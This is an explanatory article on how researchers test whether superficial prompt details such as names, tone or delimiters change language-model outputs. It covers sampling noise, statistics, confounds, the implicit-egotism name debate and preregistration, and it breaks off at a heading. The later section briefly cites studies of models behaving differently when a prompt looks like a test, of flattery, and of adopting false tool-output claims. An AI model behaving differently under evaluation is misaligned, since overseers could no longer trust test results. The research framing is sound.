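# Testing whether superficial prompt features change what language models do

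## What it means to say a prompt detail changes a model's behaviour

A large language model is the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. It takes in text, called the prompt, and produces more text in reply. Many studies report that the reply changes with small details of the prompt, such as a name, a polite phrase, an assigned role, or the punctuation between the options in a list. In a well-known example from hiring, a tester gives a model the same job application twice, changing only the applicant's name, and gets a different answer.

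Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, ran a test of this sort on 2,484 public résumés. One applicant, an HR administrator, appears as both Mrs. Emily Walker and Mr. Ryan Allen, with identically worded work history, education and skills. Across all the résumés, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini estimated salaries $899 higher on average for the male versions. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, also varied names on matched résumés, but found little or no bias in any of four models. These results may not conflict, because Keita and colleagues changed titles, pronouns and some descriptive phrases along with the name, and they asked for salaries, while Roy and colleagues asked for scores and shortlists. Before saying that the name "changes the model's behaviour", a researcher has to specify what was changed and which output was measured, and has to know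 how much the model's answers vary when nothing changes.

### How a model produces an answer

Software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Anthropic's *Glossary* puts a token at roughly 3.5 English characters for its Claude models. From the whole sequence of tokens the model calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of them, as a candidate for what comes next. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

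pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. The program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling. It adds the token to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one.

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) works through a toy case in which a customer-service model has four possible next tokens, with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The table gives their probabilities at three temperatures. The last column follows from the others because the squares of the probabilities in a row add up to the chance that two runs pick the same token.

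| Temperature | Look up order | Escalate case | Ask to clarify | Deny request | Chance that two runs differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 | 24% |
| 1 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 | 53% |
| 2 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 | 68% |

So at a temperature of 1, this model would take different actions on two runs of the same prompt more than half the time. Each chosen token becomes part of the text the model uses to calculate the next one, so a single early difference can change the rest of the reply.

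At temperature zero, the program always takes the top-scoring token instead of drawing one at random. This should make replies repeatable, but they can still vary. In a 2025 experiment described in Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a large open model answered the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different replies. The replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The variation came from rounding. Computers round as they add, so summing the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and a server changes the order depending on how many other requests it is handling. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, this small difference can change which one ranks first. When the experimenters fixed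 the order of addition, all 1,000 replies were identical. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) traces the same behaviour to the same cause.

Commercial services do not generally fix the order, and Anthropic warns customers that identical inputs may produce different outputs even at temperature zero. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave temperature out of their requests, so testers cannot count on being able to set it for some of the newest models. Developers also cannot switch off these models' reasoning step, and generating reasoning before the answer gives two runs many more points at which they can diverge.

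Different replies to Emily's and Ryan's prompts are weak evidence that the name matters, because a model can also give different replies to the same prompt. The tester needs to know how often the replies differ when Emily's prompt is repeated. *Bias in the Tails* (2026), a study of résumé summaries in which only the applicant's name differs, ran every prompt twice for this reason, and Keita and colleagues added a small baseline of repeated prompts.

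### Four claims that sound alike

Somebody who says that the name matters might mean any of these:

- With this résumé and this prompt, the model gives Ryan a higher salary than Emily.
- Across many résumés, prompts and names, the model gives men higher salaries than women on average.
- The model's salaries move about whenever anyone rewords the prompt, whatever the change.
- The model gives men higher salaries because it infers the applicant's gender from the name.

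The claim about a single wording is the easiest to establish. A tester runs each of the two prompts perhaps a hundred times and compares the answers. If the answers differ by more than chance would explain, the claim holds, but only for that pair of prompts. The claim is also nearly trivial, because every token in the prompt enters the calculation of the scores, so almost any edit shifts the probabilities a little. The size of the shift is more interesting. Keita and colleagues point out that outputs for a single résumé can differ in either direction, even in data where the average clearly leans one way. Someone who tries enough pairs can therefore find one to illustrate either conclusion.

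A claim about the average effect of a feature needs a sample of wordings, each run with and without the feature, and a statement of what the average is over. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates prediction noise, which comes from the model answering the same question differently each time, from data noise, which comes from the tester having picked these questions instead of other equally good ones. Running a few prompts a thousand times nearly eliminates the prediction noise but does not reduce the data noise, so repeats cannot replace more prompts. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, similarly distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy over the wider population of similar questions, according to ExecutiveGov's summary.

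A model is generally unstable if its performance varies among prompts that mean the same thing, whether or not any particular change consistently raises or lowers it. Testing for this requires many rewordings of a prompt and a measure of how much performance varies among them. *DOVE*, by Habba, Arviv and colleagues, used multiple-choice tests and varied the numbering of the options, the separators between them, their order, the phrasing of the instruction and the number of worked examples, producing more than 6,500 versions of each question. The accuracy of one model, OLMo, on one test ranged from 1% to 99% depending on the version. The orderings include one that puts the correct answer first, however, so a strong habit of choosing the first option could by itself produce such a range. Still, paraphrasing the instruction alone changed the accuracy of another model, Mistral, by 8 percentage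 points. The models were all small, with one to eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and well behind today's best.

Instability and an average effect can each exist without the other. A model's salary figures might change with every rewording yet be the same for men and women on average, or they might barely change with rewording but always be $900 lower for the woman. Instability does, however, produce many apparent "effects" in tests that use a single wording. If swapping Emily for Claire changes the salary as much as swapping Emily for Ryan, the tester has shown that the model is unstable but has no evidence yet about gender.

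A claim about mechanism requires the most evidence. The tester has to measure or block the step thought to produce the effect, and show that the effect appears and disappears with that step. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, did something close to this for race. They sent three models 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice, and signalled that the user was Black or White with one of four cues: a first name, a dialect, an earlier conversation or a plain statement. They then had the same models guess the user's race from the same prompts.

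The models seldom guessed a user's race from a name, though they usually should have if names worked by making a model infer race. GPT-5.2 guessed that users with typically Black names were Black in 9% to 36% of cases, depending on the list of names, and LLaMA-3.1 did so in 5% to 11%. When the prompt stated the user's race, both got it right 99% of the time. When GPT-5.2 did guess, its salary advice differed more by the race it guessed than by the race the researchers had signalled. It recommended $1,239 more to users it guessed were Black than to users it guessed were White, while the signalled race made a difference of $238. OLMo-2 never guessed that a user was Black from African American dialect, yet its answers shifted with dialect more than those of either other model, so the dialect seems to affect its answers directly, without any inference about who is speaking.

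This is good evidence against a simple explanation, but weaker evidence for any particular alternative. A model's guess when asked may not reflect what happened inside it while it was giving advice, as Tonneau and colleagues acknowledge, and the guesses weren't randomly assigned. But the comparison of cues is hard to dismiss, because in eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two of the cues gave racial gaps in opposite directions. A study that used only one of those cues could have reported an "effect of race" with the wrong sign for the others.

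### What makes a feature superficial

Those four claims all concern what a model does. Calling the feature superficial adds a judgement about what the model ought to do, namely that the feature should make no difference to the correct or appropriate response. Experiments cannot supply that judgement, and it changes with the task. A software engineer's first name should not affect advice about her salary, but it should affect the greeting in a letter to her. The sex that a name suggests can matter to a question about abdominal pain. A persona prompt, which gives the model a role or character, often changes the task itself. Someone who asks for photosynthesis explained by a primary-school teacher wants the role to change the explanation, so a model that ignored it would be failing.

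Careful studies build their prompts so that it is easy to defend the judgement that a detail is irrelevant. Tonneau and colleagues kept only medical cases in which the right advice does not depend on race or gender, included every legitimate ground for a pay difference in the salary questions, and chose legal questions that have the same answer whoever asks. For changes of format, Habba and colleagues call prompts "intent-preserving" if somebody designed them to convey the same meaning. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because the model has no access to the designer's intention.

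The Emily and Ryan résumés are a harder case. Emily's calls her an "understanding" professional and a "people manager", while Ryan's calls him "technical" and a "technical lead". Keita and colleagues chose such phrases because people often describe women and men in these terms. But an employer might pay a technical lead more than a people manager for reasons unconnected with gender, so some of the $899 could be a sensible response to a different description. Any steady difference counts against the model if the feature is superficial, because the right effect is then zero. When the feature carries relevant information, a tester has to say how large the effect should have been before calling it too large.

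### The statistical vocabulary

A hypothetical test can illustrate most of the terms. A tester asks a model whether to invite applicants to interview, with 400 applications under men's names and 400 under women's. The model's answer is yes for 60% of the men and 52% of the women.

The *effect size* is how big the difference is: 8 percentage points here, $899 in the GPT-4o-mini example.

The *standard error* is how far the estimate would typically be from the true value if the tester repeated the test with fresh prompts. For the difference between the two percentages, it is √(0.60 × 0.40 / 400 + 0.52 × 0.48 / 400), or about 3.5 points. That formula assumes 800 independent answers. If the tester had used 40 résumés and run each ten times under each kind of name, answers about the same résumé would tend to be similar, and the formula would give too small an error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals*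 (Miller, 2024) gives corrected formulas for language models, and *evalci* (2026), which describes a software package built on them, says the corrected error can be more than three times the uncorrected one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that answers to rewordings of one question are related in the same way, and cites a finding that the standard errors in typical model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

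A *confidence interval* is the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well. The usual 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, and intervals built this way contain the true value in 95% of studies. For the interview test, the interval runs from 1 to 15 points in the men's favour. If the standard error were three times as large, the interval would run from 13 points in the women's favour to 29 in the men's, and the tester would have learned very little.

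The *p-value* is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the feature had no effect. Here it is about 0.02. If names made no difference, roughly two in a hundred such tests would still show a gap of 8 points or more. The p-value is not the probability that names make no difference, and a low one doesn't mean the effect is big enough to matter. In GPT-5.2's legal answers, Tonneau and colleagues found that each extra school grade of reading difficulty in the prompt was associated with a 0.2 percentage point drop in the chance of a "yes" (p < 0.001). That effect is almost certainly real, but it is so small that almost nobody would notice it.

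A *false positive* is a test result that shows an effect where none exists. Researchers commonly accept a result when its p-value is under 0.05, so on average one in twenty tests of features that do nothing will give a false positive. Someone who tests twenty harmless changes of delimiter (the character that separates the parts of a prompt) has a 64% chance of getting at least one.

A *confound* is something that changes along with the feature and could produce the effect by itself. Testing more prompts does not remove it. The descriptive phrases in the Emily and Ryan résumés are a confound. When Keita and colleagues gave both versions the same phrases, the name, title and pronouns accounted for only a third to three fifths of the salary gap in the cases where they had a detectable effect. Changing only the name would not fully solve the problem either, because a name signals education, income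 and citizenship as well as race and gender.

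## What went wrong in research on human names

Psychologists have had the same trouble with confounds. In the 2000s, one group reported that people's names influence where they live, what work they do and whom they marry. The correlations did appear in public records, but a later researcher traced most of them to causes other than the names, using checks that also work on prompts.

### The name-letter effect and implicit egotism

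The research grew out of the name-letter effect, a small preference people have for the letters in their own names over other letters. The Belgian psychologist Jozef Nuttin reported it in 1985. He gave pairs of schoolgirls the same list of letters, some from each girl's name, and asked each girl to circle the ones she preferred. Each tended to choose the letters from her own name. Since both had judged the same list, the difference between them could not come from some letters being prettier or more common than others. In 1987 he asked 2,047 students, working in 12 languages, to mark their six favourite letters of the alphabet. Students marked 30% of the letters in their names, 20% of the letters not in their names, and 46% of their initials. Dozens of later studies have found the effect, and hardly anyone now disputes it.

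Pelham, Mirenberg and Jones (2002), in *Why Susie sells seashells by the seashore*, proposed that this preference influences even major decisions. They argued that people unconsciously favour anything connected with themselves, and called this attraction implicit egotism. In their ten studies, men called Louis were over-represented in St. Louis, as were people called Dennis or Denise among dentists. Two more papers from the same group reported that people disproportionately live in towns and on streets that share their surnames, and marry people whose names resemble their own. Most modern social psychology textbooks came to include these findings.

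Nearly all of these studies compare an actual count with an expected one. If 5% of grooms and 4% of brides in a county have surnames beginning with A, then 0.2% of marriages should join two people with that initial, assuming names play no part in who marries whom. Adding up over the alphabet gives the expected number of same-initial marriages. The actual number is then divided by the expected number, so a result of 1 means no effect and 1.15 means 15% more matches than expected. The counts came from large databases and were hard to dispute. The expectations were the weak point, because they hold only if people with different names are otherwise alike.

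### The same correlations, with other causes

In *Spurious?*, Simonsohn (2011) examined all three papers, which contained 16 field studies in total. He reproduced most of the correlations and then looked for other explanations.

Simonsohn's check of the dentist finding is a good example of how he worked. Pelham's group had compared the number of dentists named Dennis with the numbers named Jerry and Walter, because the three names ranked 40th, 39th and 41st in the 1990 US census. If equally common names were also equally common among dentists, a third of the dentists with these names would be called Dennis, but nearly half were. Simonsohn then counted lawyers with the same names.

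| | Dennis | Jerry | Walter | Expected for each name | Ratio for Dennis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dentists | 482 | 257 | 270 | 336 | 1.43 |
| Lawyers | 2,889 | 1,411 | 2,000 | 2,100 | 1.38 |

The ratio in the second row is nearly the same, but implicit egotism cannot explain it, because the word "lawyer" is no closer to Dennis than to Jerry or Walter. Age is the more likely explanation. Walter is an older name, so more of the Walters in the census had retired, while more of the Dennises were of working age and would be over-represented in any profession. Denise followed the same pattern, with a ratio of 1.72 among lawyers compared with Beverly and Tammy.

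A placebo test repeats a test in a case where the proposed cause cannot operate. If the effect still turns up, it must have another source there, and that source may account for some or all of the original result. The comparison with Jerry and Walter gives no evidence of an extra pull towards dentistry, because the difference between 1.43 and 1.38 is well within chance (p = 0.25), but it doesn't rule out a small one. A similar check undermined the claim that people called George or Geoffrey are drawn to the geosciences. They had written 24% more geoscience dissertations than expected, but also 32% more dissertations in the other sciences.

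Pelham's group anticipated some of these problems. Parents in Georgia might be fond of the name George, so the group looked at people who had moved to Georgia from other states. But names popular in one state tend to be popular in neighbouring states, where many of the movers come from, and some movers are returning to the state where they were born. Simonsohn therefore looked at the other states as well. Where George was common among people who had grown up in a state, it was usually common among newcomers too. Georgia fitted the pattern, with the name given to 0.83% of people who had grown up there and 0.82% of newcomers.

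Another remedy is to choose better comparison names. Eric and Erica became popular with parents in the same years, and people usually marry someone of about their own age, so Erics will marry Ericas more often than the overall popularity of the names implies. Simonsohn used 7.6 million Texas marriages to find, for each name, three others whose bearers married a very similar mix of people, such as Michael, Douglas and Russell for Stephen. He excluded partners who shared the name's initial from the matching, because including them could have hidden the effect he was testing for. With these controls, the overall ratio for 12 pairs of similar first names was 1.00, compared with 1.08 in the original study, and no single pair was reliably above 1. Part of the drop came from using marriage records instead of the original study's joint phone book listings. People listed together may be parent and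 child, and parents often give children names like their own.

Raphael Silberzahn and Eric Uhlmann describe a similar experience in *Putting the Self in Self-Correction*. In 2013 they had reported, from more than 200,000 records, that German professionals with noble-sounding surnames such as Kaiser ("emperor") were managers more often than those called Koch ("cook") or Bauer ("farmer"). They had controlled for how common each surname was with a formula that assumed a straight-line relationship, but the real one was curved. When Simonsohn compared matched names in an expanded version of the data, the difference disappeared. How a study controls for a variable therefore matters, and matching is often safer than a formula because it depends less on guessing the shape of the relationship correctly.

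To control for ethnicity, Simonsohn restricted the sample instead. People tend to marry within their ethnic group, and each group has its own stock of surnames, so even a tiny minority can distort the total. Marriages between two Patels, two Nguyens, two Kims or two Trans made up 0.11% of Texas marriages in 2001 but 17.6% of the excess of same-surname marriages. He therefore looked only at couples in which both partners had typically Hispanic surnames. Same-initial marriages were still 1.14 times as common as expected, but the ratio fell to 1.00 when he excluded couples who shared their whole surname. In Liberty County, Florida, which the original study had used, the ratio was still 1.16 after same-surname couples were excluded. About half of that county's people were Black in 1900, and interracial marriage was illegal in Florida until 1967.

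### Near matches and reverse causation

Among the Hispanic Texans, couples with identical surnames were 1.77 times as common as expected. Ethnicity was unlikely to be the reason, but implicit egotism might have been. If a man is attracted to a surname because it is like his own, he should also be somewhat attracted to one that differs by a single letter. A near-match test checks for this. In a larger set of Texas marriages, 32.1% of grooms called Gonzalez married a Gonzalez, against 19.3% of grooms with other names. But 10.6% of grooms called Gonzalez married a Gonzales, against 10.8% of the other grooms. Across ten pairs of similar surnames, identical matches were 1.9 times as common as expected, and near matches were 0.97 times as common.

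Pelham suggested in an interview that people might dislike names that are almost identical to their own. Simonsohn replied that the dislike would have to cancel the attraction almost perfectly in pair after pair of names, including looser pairs such as Mora and Morales, where nobody would expect it.

An effect that is strong for identical names but absent for names one letter apart suggests that one name was copied from the other. Some brides in these records had already taken the groom's surname before they applied for the licence, for instance because the couple had divorced and were remarrying. This is reverse causation, because the relationship led to the shared surname and not the other way round. Of the 1,484 couples with matching surnames who married in Texas in 2001, at least 68 appeared to be remarrying. They explain only a small part of the excess over the 251 matching couples expected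 by chance, but the search could detect only some of the remarriages and none of the couples who had first married in church or abroad.

The case is stronger for towns. Pelham's group had found that 27 of 30 common surnames were more frequent in towns whose names contained them (Williams in Williamsburg, for example) than in the country as a whole. Simonsohn had an assistant look up the founders of the towns where the matching surname was most concentrated. The assistant identified the founders of 95 towns, and 72% of those towns had a founder with the matching surname. A founder's relatives and descendants could easily make a name common in a small place. The percentage would probably be lower for towns where the surname was less concentrated, but the correlation most needs explaining in the towns where it was most concentrated.

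Family firms can produce the same pattern. Anseel and Duyck reported in 2008 that Belgian employees disproportionately worked for companies that shared their initial, with a ratio of 1.13 in a sample of 528,007. PsyPost's *Does your name dictate your life choices* describes a follow-up in which Simonsohn separated one-letter matches from three-letter matches. The one-letter effect disappeared, while sharing three letters raised the match between person and company 64-fold, because many people work at firms that they or their relatives founded.

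Only one of the original findings had no obvious confound. Among 485 people, 94 had died in a town whose name contained their birthday number, as when someone born on 2 February dies in Two Rivers, compared with 70 expected by chance. Simonsohn obtained a larger sample by counting matches on the day of the month alone, and found 967 people, compared with 954.5 expected by chance. Data on 12.8 million New York voters also showed no preference for street or house numbers that matched their birthdays. The original result was probably a false positive.

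Defenders of implicit egotism could say that their one idea explained all 16 studies, while the critics needed a different explanation for each. Simonsohn did not accept this as evidence. If every study has a flaw that could produce its result, running more of them does not strengthen the conclusion.

### A correlation that isn't there, and one with another cause

Marcello Gallucci had already criticised the 2002 paper, in 2003, for a quite different reason. He thought it contained no reliable correlation to explain.

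*What's in a Name* (Dyjas, Grasman and colleagues, 2012) illustrates the dispute with the study of "Saint" cities. Pelham's group had counted 3,956 men who died in a city named after a saint who shared their first name. That was 14% more than the expected 3,476, an excess very unlikely to arise by chance. Gallucci pointed out that the entire excess came from St. Louis. Without that city, the count was 1,729, below the expected 1,981. When he tested the 27 names separately, he found a reliable effect in the predicted direction for only six and in the opposite direction for four. Pelham's group replied that a tiny place such as St. Gabriel should not be given the same weight as St. Louis.

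Both sides had a point, because combining all the cities hides their differences, and testing each one separately ignores what they have in common. Dyjas and colleagues used a model between these extremes, in which each city has its own effect, drawn from one shared distribution. They found that the data for the Saint cities were about 2.5 times as likely if there was no average effect as if there was one, which is weak evidence for Gallucci's side.

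For the towns that contain surnames, the same analysis gave the opposite answer, with the data about 37 times as likely if there was an effect as if there was none. But these towns often had a founder with the matching surname, which is an obvious alternative explanation for the correlation. Dyjas and colleagues drew no conclusion about its cause.

Simonsohn says he disagreed with Gallucci. He thought the correlations were sizeable, widespread and statistically significant, but that implicit egotism was the wrong explanation for them. A researcher can use more records and a better statistical model to settle whether a correlation exists, but these do not remove a confound.

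### The replies and the later evidence

Pelham and his colleague Mauricio Carvallo published a rebuttal in 2011, which Pelham summarised on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog. Pelham thought several of Simonsohn's tests were biased against the hypothesis, and that many of the studies were less powerful than they looked. He also said that the Texas marriage data still showed a clear effect for the most similar pairs of first names, such as Eric and Erica or Carl and Carla, even with Simonsohn's strict method. This would be better evidence if Pelham had picked those pairs out of the 12 before seeing the results.

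His other argument was that laboratory experiments are the best way to rule out confounds, and that these do show implicit egotism. He complained that Simonsohn had not explained why an effect found in the laboratory should vanish outside it. But Simonsohn had explained this by arguing that a slight preference can change a decision only when a person is nearly indifferent between the options, and that few people are nearly indifferent between two spouses or two careers. Simonsohn thought the most convincing real-life evidence came from donations to hurricane victims, where a small preference might well decide who gives. His reply to the rebuttal, *In Defense of Diligence* (Simonsohn, 2011), said that evidence or logic contradicted each of its specific objections. It also accused Pelham's group of almost never using controls and of sometimes misreporting facts in ways that made confounds look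 less important.

Pelham and Carvallo revisited the question in 2015 using census records from the United States and England, which let them control for gender, ethnicity and education. Nautilus' *Are You More Likely to Be a Baker If You’re Named “Baker”?* (2016) reports that they found men whose surnames were traditional male occupations, such as Baker or Farmer, did that work more often than expected by chance. They also found signs that people tend to marry someone who shares their birthday number.

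The new controls deal with several of the old objections, but surnames like Baker raise another, because they began as descriptions of people's work, and families pass on trades, aptitudes and social position along with names. *Occupational structure of bearers of Jewish rabbinical, occupational and generic surnames* (2020) found that occupations still differ between these groups, and suggested family origin as the likely reason. *What's in a Surname?* (2015) tested whether people called Smith inherit the build of blacksmiths and people called Tailor the build of tailors. Smiths were more common among elite athletes in events that favour a heavy build, but Tailors were not more common in events that favour a light one, and the two groups did not differ in basic measures of physique. Neither study shows that inheritance explains the 1880 bakers, but it could, and controlling for education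 would not rule it out.

Simonsohn told Nautilus that he had become more sceptical since 2011. He had analysed about 14,000 job interviews to see whether interviewers gave higher ratings to candidates who shared their initials or their name, and found no effect. Interview ratings are ambiguous judgements, so a slight preference might influence them. But he never published the analysis, so others cannot check it.

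Two later studies are more favourable to the hypothesis. Levy, Markell and Cerf (2019), in *Polar Similars*, analysed 421 million potential matches on a dating app and found that pairs with the same initials were 11.3% more likely to exchange contact details. The absolute difference was tiny, because very few potential matches exchanged details at all. They controlled for ethnicity in this part of the analysis, but first names also vary with birth year, so a good test would also need pairs of similar ages.

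Chatterjee, Mishra and Mishra reported in 2023 that the first letter of a name predicts people's professions, based on computer analysis of text. PsyPost's *New psychology research reveals surprising link between your name* says that the link was weaker where access to higher education was greater, and that it grew stronger for women as they gained more freedom to choose careers. The researchers believe people use a matching profession to express their identity, according to DrBicuspid's *The reason you chose to be a dentist may surprise you*. These patterns fit this explanation, but they are correlations, and the data do not follow individuals over time.

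It remains plausible that names have a small effect on decisions people barely care about. The evidence that they affect which career, home or spouse people choose still depends on comparing people who also differ in many other ways.

### Strikeouts, grades and lifespans

Two smaller disputes about initials came down to how researchers averaged and grouped their data.

Baseball scorers record a strikeout as K. *Moniker Maladies* (Nelson and Simmons, 2007) reported that, over 93 years of Major League Baseball, batters whose names begin with K struck out more than others, supposedly because they mind striking out slightly less. McCullough and McWilliams disputed this in 2010. According to Simonsohn's summary of their result, the effect becomes much weaker when each player is weighted by his turns at bat, because it comes mainly from the players who bat least. Neither average is simply a mistake,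 since the unweighted one describes the typical player and the weighted one the typical turn at bat. But a player who seldom bats has a very noisy strikeout rate, and the theory gives no reason to expect initials to matter mainly for him.

Nelson and Simmons also found that students whose names begin with C or D had lower grades than those whose names begin with A or B, especially if they liked their initials. The A and B students did no better than students whose initials are not grades, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *What's in a Name?*. This finding is harder to explain away because the analyses controlled for age, race and country of origin. Simonsohn could suggest only that parents with good grades might avoid names beginning with C or D, which would not explain why liking one's initials should matter. McCullough and McWilliams challenged this work too, in their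 2011 paper *Students with the initial "A" don't get better grades*.

The other dispute was about lifespan. In 1999 Christenfeld and colleagues reported that people whose initials spell something pleasant, such as ACE, live longer than those whose initials spell something unpleasant, such as PIG. *Ahead of others in the authorship order*, a study of academic authors' names, still repeated the claim in its introduction years later. But in 2005 Morrison and Smith traced the result to grouping people by year of death. If a set of initials becomes steadily more common among newborns, people with those initials will be younger than average. Those who die in any given year will then tend to be younger too, even if initials have no effect on health. When Morrison and Smith grouped people by year of birth instead, the effect disappeared.

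### Which checks carry over to prompts

Suppose a tester reports that a model recommends dentistry to users called Dennis more often than to users called Walter. This resembles the original claim about dentists, but unlike Pelham's group, the tester can put either name into the same prompt at random, so the user's age, education and home town are the same with both names. Reverse causation is also impossible, because the model's answer cannot change a name already in the prompt.

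Testers lose this advantage if they collect real conversations instead of writing prompts. In those conversations, polite users might well get better answers. That could be because politeness helps, because people become ruder after a bad answer, or because people who write politely also explain their problems more clearly.

Random assignment removes the confounds that come from the people who bear a name, but the names Dennis and Walter still differ in more than their resemblance to the word "dentist". If the prompt doesn't give the user's age, the model may treat Walter as an older man and be less likely to recommend any new career to him. The model also learns from text about a world in which more Dennises than Walters worked as dentists, and that correlation could cause it to treat the names differently even if the correlation had nothing to do with people liking their own names.

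Simonsohn's checks help with this second kind. As a placebo test, the tester can check whether the model also recommends law more often to Dennis. The tester can also compare Dennis with better matched names, which suggest a man of the same age and background but do not resemble "dentist". Using several would show whether one unusual name is producing the whole result, as St. Louis did among the Saint cities.

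A near-match test needs more care because a model receives names as tokens, and two names that look almost identical to a person, such as Gonzalez and Gonzales, may have no tokens in common. If Dennis has an effect and Denny has none, resemblance to "dentist" may never have been the cause, or the model may not register the resemblance between the two names.

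## Stating the claim and registering the test in advance

The claim "Politeness makes models more accurate" doesn't specify which prompts, models or outcomes it covers, so both believers and sceptics can find support in existing experiments. *Mind Your Tone* (2025) tested GPT-4o on 50 questions, each written in five tones and asked ten times per tone, and found that it scored higher when the prompt was rude. In *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025), which covers three other models, neutral or very polite prompts scored higher than very rude ones in 27 of 36 comparisons, although Gemini 2.0 Flash showed no statistically significant effect. *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025) also compares polite and non-polite prompts, but measures the length of the reply.

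### Turning the slogan into a claim

The tester first has to choose which prompts to compare. If the test compares polite prompts with rude ones, any gap might come entirely from rudeness making responses worse, so a claim about politeness needs a neutral prompt for comparison. "The effect of politeness" also has no definite meaning until the tester specifies the polite wording, because, as *Compared to What?* (2026) points out, nobody can change any attribute of a prompt without changing its text. The tester can limit the claim to one phrase, such as "Could you please", or define the effect as an average over a list of polite phrases.

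The target quantity is the exact average difference that the study sets out to estimate. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026), which concerns simulated users, writes it in a form that adapts easily to politeness:

Δ = E[Y | do(tone = polite, rest = default)] − E[Y | do(tone = neutral, rest = default)]

Y is the outcome, here 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and E is its average. The "do" means the tester sets the tone, instead of finding polite and neutral prompts in existing conversations. The tester keeps everything else in the prompt at declared values. The formula is incomplete until the tester lists the wordings, tasks and models that the average covers. A full version might say that adding a polite phrase, drawn at random from a list of 40, raises the share of correct answers, averaged over 600 questions from a named science test and two named models.

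The tester then chooses the smallest difference that would matter, say 2 percentage points. This number depends on how the result will be used, so it can't be derived from statistics. One sensible yardstick is the effect of harmless rewording. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) examines whether models behave differently when a prompt looks like a test, and one of its registered hypotheses is that this framing has a larger effect than a paraphrase. The smallest difference that matters also determines how many items the study needs. That project planned 480 items to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference, and detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many.

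Finally, the tester writes down which results would count against the claim. For the politeness study, a confidence interval wholly above zero, with an estimate of at least 2 points, would support the claim. An interval wholly below 2 points would count against it, and anything else would leave the question open. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), a study of a test for flattery in models, set a limit of this kind at 4.5 points in either direction. Only one of its null results, a difference of 0.7 points on 196 questions, was precise enough to pass an equivalence test, which checks whether an effect is smaller than the limit.

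The test must also leave room for the outcome to change in the predicted direction. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026) describes three studies of whether Claude Opus 5 adopts a false claim more readily when it arrives as the output of a software tool. The second study met its registered criterion. In the third, the model adopted the false claim from plain text in all 60 trials, so the tool version could not score higher. The prediction failed, but the result revealed little about the effect of tool output.

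### Why selective reporting is so easy

Trying another version of a psychology experiment means recruiting more people, but with a model it takes seconds and costs pennies. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, argues that this ease is risky because prompt studies also involve many choices with no obvious right answer, including the wording, the model, the settings and the treatment of refusals. Readers of the published paper can't see the failed attempts. To show how much the choices matter, she tested whether an arbitrary number in the prompt pulls a model's numerical estimates towards it, using 2,430 combinations of models, prompts, questions and analysis rules. Depending on the combination, the pull was stronger than is typical in people, absent or reversed.

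If a tester tries enough features that do nothing, some will appear to have an effect, as with the twenty delimiters mentioned earlier. Each of those tests has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing. If the tests are independent, the chance that all 20 find nothing is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so the chance of at least one false finding is 64%. That chance is somewhat lower if the tester compares all 20 with the same run of a plain prompt, because the results are then related. A tester can also reach 20 tests with fewer ideas, for example by trying five polite phrases on two models and scoring the results in two ways.

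A false positive found this way will look large. In the earlier example about interview decisions, the standard error was 3.5 points, so only a gap of about 7 points or more would be significant. Anyone who reports only the significant results from such tests will therefore report large effects, whether or not any effect exists.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests (*Fairness Hacking*, 2023). With 20 tests, a p-value has to be below 0.0025, and the chance of any false positive falls back to just under 5%. This works only if the tester counts every test, and a reader who sees one prompt in a paper cannot know about the other 19.

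### Prompt-hacking and p-hacking

Psychologists call this kind of search p-hacking, which *Big little lies* (2023) defines as a set of strategies for turning non-significant results into significant ones. Kosch and Feger (2025), in *Prompt-Hacking*, argue that rewording prompts until a model gives the desired output is much the same practice. They also coin "PARKing" ("Prompt Adjustments to Reach Known Outcomes"), after HARKing, which means inventing a hypothesis once the results are known. They admit that statistical tests are neutral tools that people can misuse, whereas a model has biases before anyone tunes the prompt. For most data analysis, their advice is therefore "just don't do it".

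Kosch and Feger write about researchers who use a model to analyse data. Someone who studies the model itself can't follow their advice, but the comparison still holds for the search, since in both cases a researcher tries many versions and reports one.

A p-hacked result is usually a chance pattern that disappears in fresh data. Some hacked prompts are like this, but others have a real and repeatable effect. If one polite phrase in 20 raises a model's accuracy by 5 points through some quirk of its tokens, everyone who reruns that phrase will see a gain of about 5 points, but this doesn't show that politeness helps in general. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) warns that a tuned prompt can look reproducible for this reason. Sharing the code doesn't solve the problem, because it lets others repeat only the version that the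 researcher chose to publish. Outsiders also have to try wordings that the researcher did not select.

### What to register

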